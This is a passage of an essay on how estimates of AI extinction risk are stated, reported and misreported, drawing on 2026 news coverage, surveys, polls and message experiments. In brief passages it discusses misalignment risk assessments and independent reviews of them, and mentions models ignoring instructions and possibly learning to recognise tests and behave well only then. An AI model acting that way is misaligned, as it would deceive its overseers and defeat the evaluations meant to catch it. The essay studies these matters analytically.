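Most of Hubinger's qualifications can fit in a headline. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and a Chinese report, 界面's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* (2026), both included the lower limit, the ten years and the source in their headlines. The Chinese report also kept "personally" in its summary. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the decade out of the headline. The story's first sentence included it, as shown by the excerpt in lamplighter's post *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'* (2026), but people who saw only the headline would have missed it.

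Other changes were more misleading. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and her summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's post. Axios opened its story by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger had written "the next decade". Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed both to Coxon. By the calculation above, this more than doubles the implied risk by 2030. The article itself attributes the number correctly, so a reader who went past the headline could have spotted the error.

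Some accounts also changed the source of a warning. Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, presented Coxon's report of other people's beliefs as Coxon's own claim. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) described Hubinger as a former employee and his "more than 10%" as a "precise probability". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented one employee's estimate as a threat by the company. Newport quotes Hubinger's post accurately, so he was presumably making a point rather than misreading it.

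Some retellings weakened the warning. Fortune (2026) wrote that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life", where Coxon had written "the people building AI" and "kill us all". "Some" misreports Coxon but is probably more accurate, since many people who build AI think the danger is remote. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) gave neither a probability nor a date.

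The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* was unusually careful. It explained that Hubinger's estimate was personal, not a company forecast, and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. There are only about a dozen of these examples, and some come from small websites, so they can't show how often news reports got the warnings wrong.

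### Alarm, dismissal and suspicion

Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty, Gaydio reports. They could all have reacted this way without misreading the warning because, as with the dam, someone can think a 10% chance of disaster is worth spending a lot to prevent.

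Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop", and that markets and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the harm. He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, because the Pentagon was fighting the company in court and moving its classified work elsewhere. Still, others share his forecast that people will deal with the danger as it develops, and his motive doesn't make it wrong.

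David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic must pause its planned share sale until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. The demand fit the warning poorly, since the whistleblower, Coxon, had not accused Anthropic of deceiving investors. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to do so.

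Many people suspected a sales pitch, because an AI that could kill everyone must be very powerful and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon answered that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

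That is a good answer for Coxon, but it doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain the results, which included a call to halt the share sale and bills to stop the company's main line of work. The company used far milder language in its filing to investors. Executives may still have seen some advantage in the attention. And even if everyone involved was sincere, the warning could be wrong.

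Critics also objected to the substance of the warnings. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* disputed Coxon's claim that no other human activity was as dangerous, citing a war involving a nuclear power and greenhouse gas emissions.

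Security specialists were split on what the recent break-ins by AI systems showed. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, which better security practices could address. He declined to predict the future. His view is compatible with that of Hubinger, who also thought the risk from present models was low.

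Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself. When the head of alignment science at an AI company says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair objection to relying heavily on the number. Omitting it would also have a drawback, because Coxon's "could" gave readers even less idea of how worried anybody was.

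Axios suggests that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can mean enormous uncertainty, while outsiders take it as a safety warning. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving such odds for the next generation of aircraft. If researchers say "10%" when they mean "I have no idea", they are to blame for the misunderstanding. Hubinger gave no sign of using the number that way, and the people alarmed by his post had understood it correctly.

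Coxon's message wasn't new, but his post drew over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it to Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. Fortune wrote that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people", but one person can account for several views. Hubinger's support helped, and by September most Americans opposed new data centers near them, so they were readier to hear bad news about AI. Lichtenberg adds that an idea can come to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one. His evidence is mostly about timing, so it can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

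### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

Researchers call a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe their "p(doom)". Journalists often list these figures side by side. Axios gives 10 to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, up to 20% for Elon Musk, and 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton's figure was for extinction, while Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which could leave most people alive, so Amodei's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean he is more worried. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* charts many such figures and warns that their conditions, time spans and definitions of doom vary.

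One person can have several estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 blog post, Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance that AI takes over, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of people building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period. A journalist could truthfully report his p(doom) as 20% or 46%.

Two researchers who agree about the risk can also give different figures if one figure is conditional. Suppose one researcher gives a 20% chance of extinction if superintelligence is built, and a 50% chance that someone builds it within ten years. If she thinks extinction would follow quickly and that AI could cause it in no other way, her overall figure for the next ten years is 10%. A colleague who says "10% within ten years" agrees with her, but a list of p(doom) figures would show her at 20% and the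 colleague at 10%.

Published estimates of the danger from AI aren't independent of one another. Hinton said in 2024 that his own view of the danger was above 50%, but that he gave a lower number because other well-informed people disagreed with him. That is a sensible way to form a belief, but averaging his public figure with theirs counts their opinions twice. Lists of these estimates also include only people who chose to publish a number, and people who think the question is silly rarely do.

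### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems by putting the same question to many people. In the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote in 2023 to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The survey randomly assigned them different versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

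| What would cause it | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row can't be right if the first is, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, and it can't be more probable than all of them together. The wording probably helped people imagine how it might happen. Friedman's officials seem to have given too high a probability to whatever claim they were asked about for the same reason. A few very high answers also pull the mean above the median, so one reporter can write that AI researchers put the risk at 5% and another that they put it at 16%.

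Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part. If half of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance, but only 30% of the others would have, the true share is 33%. The survey's organizers tried to limit this problem by saying little in the invitation about the questions, so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to accept. That helps, but people who like thinking about AI's future may still have replied more often.

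A 2023 newspaper essay left out most of the qualifications in an earlier survey by the same group. In the essay, Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of more than 700 researchers surveyed had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind this claim. The group had sent the survey to over 4,000 people.

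Some of the disagreement among experts would remain however carefully the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and hardly converged. A policymaker can understand Hubinger's warning and still discount it because she agrees with the superforecasters.

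### A scenario with a year in its title

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. It tells the story, month by month, of an AI company that automates its own research and soon has systems far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the company slows down and humans keep some control. In the other, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone around 2030.

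Many readers took AI 2027 for a prediction that AI would destroy humanity in 2027. AI 2027 described that year as a plausible date for the key developments, and roughly the single most likely one, but said they would more probably come later. These claims are consistent. A forecaster might give the developments a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spread the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year is then 2027, but she thinks there is an 85% chance that they won't arrive that year, and the chance that they will have arrived doesn't reach 50% until 2031.

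The level of detail probably added to the confusion. A story becomes less likely with every event added to it, though it may feel more convincing. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance. Kokotajlo's team wanted the detail because it forces a forecaster to say how one thing leads to another and gives critics something specific to attack.

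In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that he now expected the key developments in *AI 2027* to come around 2030. A *Guardian* headline in January 2026 said that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, as though he had announced a date for it. *AI 2027* is partly to blame, because it has the year in its title and, as the Reserve Bank of Australia found, people remember a date better than the conditions around it. Nobody can judge how accurate the scenario is yet, since most of its important events fall in 2027 or later.

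### What the polls found

In the summer before Coxon's post, many American voters said they expected AI to end humanity, but few treated it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, so they were hardly more likely than voters in general to make AI a priority.

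A voter can care about AI and still rank prices and health care above it, particularly if she doubts that any candidate would do much about it. Alternatively, the 27% may be too high. A commenter on the forum thread *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* warns that when pollsters ask about something people have hardly considered, the answers are easy to sway and don't affect how people act. The low priority voters give AI fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

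After the September warnings, pollsters again asked Americans about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, in which 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", while 22% thought it very small or nonexistent. About half believed that AI leaders who gave such warnings were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

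Newsrooms then simplified the poll's results, much as they had simplified the warnings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) added up the top three answers and called the result fear. Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people who chose "moderate" may not be terrified, and since the poll attached no numbers to its labels, they may have had anything from 5% to 50% in mind.

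Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This question doesn't measure probability either. Someone who thinks extinction improbable may still be "very concerned" because it would be so terrible. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, which puts the majority closer to Franzen than to Coxon.

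Most people wanted AI companies to slow down, but support for stopping depended on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered more choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. These views lasted into the autumn. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast. Mousicos' *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

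Much of the opposition to AI came before the September warnings. A Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters found 68% in favour of pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. Common Dreams reported it the day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before they could have read his post. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Concern about survival may still have risen. To find out, a pollster would need to have asked the same people the same question shortly before and after 8 September.

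A party divide has also opened. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, and his supporters may be following him, or they may trust AI companies' critics less. But *Politico* found a narrower divide over the risk of AI destroying humanity, which 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters rated as at least moderate.

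### Testing the messages

Polls can't show which warnings change people's minds. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant said how likely advanced AI, if developed, was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. The researchers call the survey small and scrappy and say they did not check carefully for errors.

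The arguments had little effect. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music. People found it more compelling than most of the real ones, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. Some of the changes in both directions were therefore probably noise, especially when people answered with a slider and could not easily select the same value again.

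In the first round, the researchers printed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their estimate and only seven raised it, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. Forty people are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the counterarguments may just have been better than the arguments. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a balanced presentation will leave people's estimates unchanged.

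The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst of all. A commenter on the study notes that the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on extinction. Participants started with a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. Anyone who started at 24% and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate, which would explain the poor result.

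Those starting figures depend heavily on how people are asked to answer. People gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons that included "under 1%" than when they typed a number. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect. When it asked members of the public for a percentage, their median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it gave others examples of very rare events and asked for odds of "1 in" some number, the median was 1 in 30 million. Neither group is likely to have had a settled view before being asked.

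In a larger and more careful set of experiments, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. They showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Immediate harms worried people more than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. Like the AI Impacts study, these experiments recorded answers soon after a single exposure, so they can't show what months of headlines do or whether anyone votes differently as a result.

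### Can a warning speed up the race?

Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans argue that a call for caution about AI can backfire. The full message is that superintelligence may come soon and could be disastrous, so people should slow down. Audiences may remember only that superintelligence is coming, which gives companies and governments a reason to hurry so that a rival doesn't get there first.

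The warning of danger should discourage racing to build superintelligence, because winning would be worthless if it killed everyone no matter who built it. A minister who hears only that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power has good reason to increase the AI budget, since coming second could be a disaster.

There is some evidence from the industry's history that warnings of AI catastrophe have encouraged people to build advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the earliest people to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but OpenAI's founders did say they wanted to make advanced AI safe, and the people who left to found Anthropic said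 much the same.

These founders remembered the danger, however. They thought that someone would build the technology anyway and that they themselves would do it more carefully. Maxwell reports that Coxon described Anthropic as a company that understands the stakes but keeps racing because it fears that others would be less responsible. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, a warning can speed up the race even when its audience remembers it in full, and retelling it better wouldn't solve the problem.

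In September, by contrast, the public reaction favoured slowing down. Within days of Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, according to Landymore. Legislators proposed pauses, and nobody prominent seems to have cited the warnings as a reason to go faster. But public statements are easy to make, and a government that decided to speed up a military AI programme after reading Hubinger's post would have no reason to announce it.

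The early history also cannot show how much difference the warnings made. Companies had other reasons to build powerful AI, above all the money that followed the success of ChatGPT, and they might have raced just as hard if nobody had mentioned extinction. The claim that audiences drop the call for caution would be easier to test. Researchers could pass a complete warning along chains of people, as in the triclosan experiments, and count how often "slow down" survives compared with "superintelligence is coming". They would need to include officials and investors, since those are the people who could speed up AI development.

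## How can an estimate of catastrophic AI risk be stated honestly and survive retelling?

A researcher who fears that AI will kill most people wants a public statement that is accurate, is easy to understand, stays accurate after an editor has cut it in half, and leads people to respond in proportion to the danger. These aims often conflict. Hardly anyone will quote two pages of careful conditions, even if they are accurate. "AI could kill us all" is easy to quote, but a minister can't use it to decide how much to spend on prevention.

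### Honesty and persuasion

An honest statement leaves its audience with a belief that the speaker holds and the evidence supports. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% because of a bad dream meets only the first condition. A company spokesman who accurately summarizes the evidence for a 1% risk while privately believing the risk is 20% meets only the second. Literal truth isn't enough either. Anthropic's sentence to investors about "concerns" was true, but investors couldn't tell from it how worried the chief executive was.

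Speakers can't control what every listener concludes, so it seems fair to hold them responsible only for misreadings they could have foreseen. After September 2026, anyone who gives a number for AI risk can foresee that headlines will shorten their statement.

Persuasion aims to make people believe or do something, whether or not the speaker shares the belief. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10% and thinks this justifies a treaty, but expects politicians to act only if the risk is 50%. If she tells them it is 50%, she is being dishonest, even if the treaty is a good idea. An honest speaker will sometimes persuade fewer people, just as openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made fewer people willing to have it.

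Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2% and knows that readers tend to overestimate small probabilities, perhaps taking 2% as 10%. She would do better to keep the 2% and make it clearer, for instance by adding "that is, 1 chance in 50", than to announce 0.5% in the hope that readers end up believing 2%. The lower figure would mislead everyone who reads carefully, including a minister's staff, and would put on record an estimate she doesn't hold.

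### What the evidence supports doing

None of the studies behind these grades followed an estimate of AI catastrophe as people retold it. The grades depend on the assumption that findings about climate, health and press releases also apply to AI risk.

| Practice | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Put a number beside the probability word | Randomized comparison in 24 countries | Strong for understanding |
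| State the grounds | Experiments in which people relied less on evidence labelled as weak | Moderate for understanding, weak for survival |
| Put the condition in the sentence most likely to be quoted | A small gain in accurate headlines in the press-release trial; cases where a separate condition got lost | Suggestive |
| Name the outcome and the date | Survey answers that shift with the wording; some September headlines that kept "decade" | Suggestive |
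| Say what would change the estimate | A vaccine experiment in which early candour limited the later loss of trust | Suggestive |
| Compare with a familiar risk | Mixed | Weak |
| Give both branches of a conditional | Arithmetic and case histories | Untested |
| Vary the detail by audience but keep the estimate | None | Untested |

Budescu recommended that the IPCC print a range every time it uses a probability word, stop the ranges overlapping, and let its authors narrow a range when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". Without numbers, words can understate the danger of AI as easily as exaggerate it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* opened by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10%, but "non-zero" could also describe a chance of one in a billion.

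A single number can also hide very different beliefs. Someone who is 90% sure that AI is fairly easy to control, with a 1% risk, and 10% sure that it is nearly impossible, with a 91% risk, will say "10%". So will someone who thinks the risk is 10% either way. The first person should be keen to fund research into whether AI is easy to control. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* makes roughly this complaint. It calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that such averages mislead and prefers to show the whole spread.

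People who quote an estimate can easily leave out a condition stated in a separate sentence, as happened with Report 9. The condition is probably harder to cut from "Unless governments do X, the chance is Y" than from "The chance is Y. This assumes that governments do not do X."

Choosing the condition for an estimate is harder with AI than with most dangers. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI risk, discussed below, points out that an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody acts, and then ask what a deflection mission would change. AI poses no danger if nobody acts, because people have to build it. Companies also try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. "Without safeguards" therefore doesn't describe any likely future, and a speaker should say which safeguards she assumes, such as those in use today.

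**Outcomes and dates.** Axios remarks that "doom" means different things to different people, and it lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20% without giving a period for either. The period could matter a great deal. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years, 63% over a century and 99.99% over about 900 years. In a long podcast interview, Yampolskiy mainly argues that nobody can keep a self-modifying system safe permanently. That claim covers a very long period, so he and Hinton may disagree less about the next decade than their numbers suggest.

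**Grounds.** *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break each guest's argument into premises across hundreds of interviews from one podcast, including this one. On existential risk, guests mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, rather than about present facts or values. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and on the current state of the technology. They differed on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts openly but left about a third of their causal claims unspoken. A single podcast is a narrow sample, but the findings suggest that a speaker who gives a number should add one sentence on how the catastrophe would come about and why she doesn't expect people to stop it.

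Comparing an estimate with a familiar risk conveys its size. A 10% risk of AI catastrophe over ten years is about 1% a year, or 40 times the yearly risk of dying on the road that the *Reactor Safety Study* gave for Americans in 1975. But officials count road deaths, while the 10% is somebody's judgment, and printing them side by side makes the judgment look like a count. The comparison also obscures a difference in outcome. If 40 times as many people died on the roads, 99% of the population would still be alive at the end of the year and able to respond, which might not be true after an AI catastrophe.

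In a 2023 essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane that half its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison leaves out the difficulty of refusing AI, since a passenger can wait for another plane. It also leaves out reasons someone might accept the risk, such as the possibility that AI will cure diseases. It is hard to predict which comparisons people will find reasonable. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that ranked kinds of comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. When Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the manual's examples two years later, people's ratings did not follow the ranking.

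Anyone who gives an estimate should also say what would change it. Russell Alexander asked this about swine flu, and nobody answered. A useful answer names something an outsider could observe and says which way, and roughly how far, it would move the estimate. It also includes at least one observation that would lower the estimate. If a speaker can think only of evidence that would raise her figure, the figure may already be too low, or she may not have reached it by reasoning.

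### Rewriting "a 10% chance of doom"

Take an invented researcher who tells a reporter, "There's a 10% chance of doom." Asked what she means, she might arrive at this:

> Unless governments hold back the most powerful AI until people can reliably control it, I think there is about a 16% chance that it kills most people by 2040. If they do hold it back, I think the chance is about 1%. I think there is a 40% chance that they will, so my overall figure is 10%. That figure is my own judgment, and I could defend anything from 3% to 25%. It rests mainly on the argument that a system better than us at planning would be hard to correct, and partly on tests in which current models ignored instructions. Nobody has a record of forecasting such events. I would halve the 16% if researchers could reliably find faults that colleagues had deliberately hidden in a model, and double it if models learned to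 recognize our tests and behave well only then.

The overall figure follows from the others, since 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 1% = 10%. The statement takes about a minute to read aloud, so an editor will cut it. Here are four headlines somebody might write from it.

| Headline | Date | Condition | What a trusting reader comes to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back AI would cut risk of mass death from 16% to 1%, says researcher | Lost | Kept, with both branches | The danger is serious and mostly avoidable |
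| 16% chance AI kills most people by 2040 unless governments act, says researcher | Kept | Kept, but vague | The danger is serious if governments do nothing |
| AI has 16% chance of killing most people, says researcher | Lost | Lost | The overall risk is 16% |
| 10% chance AI kills most people by 2040, says researcher | Kept | Not needed | The overall risk is 10% |

The first headline is the most useful to anyone who can influence the policy, but it adds a causal claim. The researcher gave the chance of disaster if governments hold AI back, and the headline attributes the whole 15-point gap to the policy. She might not believe that. Governments may be most likely to slow AI down when it is already almost under control and slowing it takes little sacrifice, in which case some of the gap would exist even if the policy had no effect. If she does think the policy would cause the drop, she should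 say so in the statement.

The third headline is the worst, and her careful wording made it possible. She led with the condition, which put 16% in her first sentence, so a reporter who drops the "unless" overstates her overall estimate by 60%. Her original remark was vaguer but contained no figure higher than that estimate. If she expects only a few seconds on television, she may do better to lead with her unconditional estimate, "a 10% chance that AI kills most people by 2040", and give the conditional ones if she has time. With a minister, she should lead with the conditional estimates, because the minister can affect which condition holds.

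She can vary the detail in this way without changing what she believes. An investor might want more about smaller accidents and who would be liable for them, and a fellow researcher would want the range and the tests. If the minister, the investor and the researcher compared notes, they should find that she gave them all the same figures of 16%, 1% and 10%.

None of the four headlines has room for the range or the reasons for the estimate. A subheading might keep the range, and "says researcher" at least shows that the estimate is somebody's judgment. She can easily test her draft by asking one colleague to write a headline for it, then asking someone who has seen only the headline what they think the risk is.

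### A "low" risk and the reasons for it

Repeating an estimate without its grounds does the most damage when those grounds are about to change. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment in high-stakes settings, roughly the danger that its AI systems might act against people's intentions where this could do great harm. The company had given earlier models ratings such as "Very low but not negligible". It raised its broad estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

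The Axios headline gives the direction of the change but not the level, though the article gives both. The OECD's headline, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), also omits the level, and a reader could easily conclude that the risk is now high. "Anthropic raises AI risk rating from 'very low' to 'low'" would have been shorter than either headline and harder to misread.

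Readers can reasonably assign very different probabilities to the same words. Anthropic's case for "low" consists of eight claims, with headings such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and another stating that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader could take these to mean a 10% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, which leaves a 4% chance of harm that nobody stops. Another could take them to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves 0.2%, a twentieth as much.

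METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have produced a rating of "low" even if the risk were higher, readers can learn very little from the rating alone.

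An example with invented numbers shows why it matters what is keeping the risk low. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing one, and to get past the safeguards. If the chances are 20%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If they are 1%, 20% and 50%, the risk is also 0.1%. Now suppose the company trains a stronger model, which raises the chance of sufficient capability to 50% in both cases. The risk rises to 5% in the first case, where limited capability was keeping it down, but only to 0.25% in the second, where good alignment was. An official who had heard only that "independent reviewers agree the risk is low" would not have known about this difference, and might well have assumed that the safeguards were working.

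The table of contents of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the review as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". This is a good summary because it keeps both the finding and the doubt, but it omits the reason for the finding. Readers would have known that the finding would expire if the entry had read "METR: risk low, mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough".

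METR put a finding and its main qualification in one sentence when it later reviewed a different section, on AI systems automating AI research. In the bold opening sentence of its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The sentence includes the date, so nobody can fairly apply it to a model released in December. METR's agreement was not guaranteed, since its review of the report's February edition had found that Anthropic's case did not adequately support calling the same kind of risk "very low".

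Sometimes the grounds for an estimate can't be published. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public then has to take more on trust, but it knows how much. The October review had likewise disclosed that the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

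### Should anyone publish such a number?

Some critics would leave the probability out altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction. She can count similar past events, but there are none. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they work out the frequency of large asteroid strikes from thousands of small ones, but there is no such theory of AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgment because of her record on other questions.

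They object to relying on such a record because a forecaster can have an excellent one on elections and wars and still exaggerate the risk of rare disasters ten-thousandfold. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second forecaster is worse under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

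Those figures depend on scoring all the forecasts together. Scoring only the 1% forecasts would reveal the fault much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 events whose real chance was one in a million. If she were right, about five of them should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. Tests on rare events could expose a forecaster who habitually exaggerates, but they would not show whether she was exaggerating about AI, which may be unlike anything in the test.

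The spread of estimates supports the critics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Data on harm from existing AI would hardly narrow the spread. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line drawn through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the line would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

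Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons, and that "an expert feels it is 10%" isn't one. They think researchers turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would rather people said bluntly, without a number, that they think the risk deserves attention.

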